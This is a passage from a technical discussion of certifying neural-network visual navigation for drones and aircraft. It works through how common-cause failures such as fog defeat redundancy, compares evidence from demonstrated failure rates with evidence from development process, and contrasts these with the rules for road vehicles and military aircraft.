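$$10^{-3}\times10^{-3}\times10^{-3}=10^{-9}.$$

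This probability is one in a billion per fix. At one fix every ten seconds, or 360 an hour, the rate is about 4 per 10 million flight hours. That would meet the target for a major failure on a large aircraft but not for a hazardous one.

Now let fog affect one fix in 1,000.

| Event | Clear weather | Fog with a second camera | Fog with a radar altimeter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network gives a false fix | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 |
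| Monitor misses it | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 |
| Second source confirms it | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| All three together | 1 in a billion | 1 in 40 | 1 in 4,000 |

With a second camera, fog alone produces an accepted false fix in one of 40,000 attempts, or about 9 per 1,000 flight hours. This is 25,000 times the rate that multiplication predicted. Yet the network's average error rate rises only from 0.10% to 0.15%, which a modest test would easily miss.

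A radar altimeter that compares the terrain below with a height map does not depend on visibility. With this altimeter, fog produces about 9 accepted false fixes per 100,000 hours. If each false fix led to a loss of control, the system would just stay within the SAIL IV rate, with almost no margin for motor failures or other causes. This advantage would disappear over flat ground.

The monitor also needs some independence from the network. The earlier runway check by Valentin and colleagues has some independence because it compares the runway corners the network outputs with the known shape of the runway.

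Operators can reduce exposure to the common cause. If a visibility sensor grounds the drone in 99% of fog, the failure rate with two cameras falls by a factor of 100. But designers can do this only for causes they have thought of, and a survey with wrong coordinates can cause errors in both sources even in clear weather.

### Demonstrated rates or sound process

Engineers disagree about what should carry the most weight in an approval. Some want a failure rate demonstrated in tests. Jiang and Yang, for example, propose approving a landing controller according to the probability that it meets a required reliability. Others put more trust in a disciplined process and an architecture that limits the effects of failures, the approach taken with ordinary aviation software.

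The case for requiring a demonstrated rate is that nobody knows how well learning assurance predicts reliability. Unlike DO-178C, which has been in use for decades, learning assurance has no service record. Two teams could follow the same steps, fill in the same documents and produce networks that differ greatly in quality. Even with the same design and settings, the eleven LARD detectors performed very differently on unfamiliar images. The architecture also needs measured rates, because without them designers would have to multiply guessed ones.

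Those who favour process reply that the most important failure rates are impossible to measure, because three billion hours of testing is impractical and retraining the network would raise the question of whether to start the tests again. A measured rate also applies only to the conditions tested, while a careful review of the ODD may reveal that nobody collected images of snow. They can also cite aviation's record. According to Valentin and colleagues, fatal accidents on commercial flights occur at a rate within one or two orders of magnitude of the one-in-a-billion target, and the industry achieved this without testing each system to that level.

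That record comes from aircraft with pilots and conventional software, so it can't simply be applied to learned systems. For small drones, the argument that enough testing is impossible is also weak. A company that wants to fly at SAIL II or III needs roughly 300 or 3,000 hours respectively without a loss of control, so it has little excuse for offering documents instead. For an airliner, the better approach is to measure the network, the monitor and the second source separately in each condition, and to use the architecture to reach the final target. Whether the system reaches that target then depends mainly on how often these parts fail together. Neither following a process nor testing each part alone can establish that rate, so designers have to test the whole system in fog, snow and any other condition that could make several parts fail at once.

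### Road vehicles and military aircraft

The rules for cars are different, partly because a car can often stop when its system is uncertain. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and the regulator can order a recall afterwards. In the European Union, an authority approves the vehicle type before sale. The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles combine an audit of the manufacturer's safety work with track and road tests. The indicative limit in these rules is one death per 10 million hours of operation. The industry standard ISO 21448 also covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as errors in interpreting a scene when the camera works properly, and a false fix fits this description.

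Armed forces approve their own aircraft and can accept risks that a civil authority would refuse. Under the US military standard MIL-STD-882E, engineers rate each hazard by severity and probability, and the more serious the remaining risk, the more senior the official who must accept it. A commander may reasonably send a drone with a 5% chance of getting lost if the alternative is to send a crew. Military use of a visual navigation system is therefore weak evidence that the system would be safe enough for a drone delivering parcels over a town.
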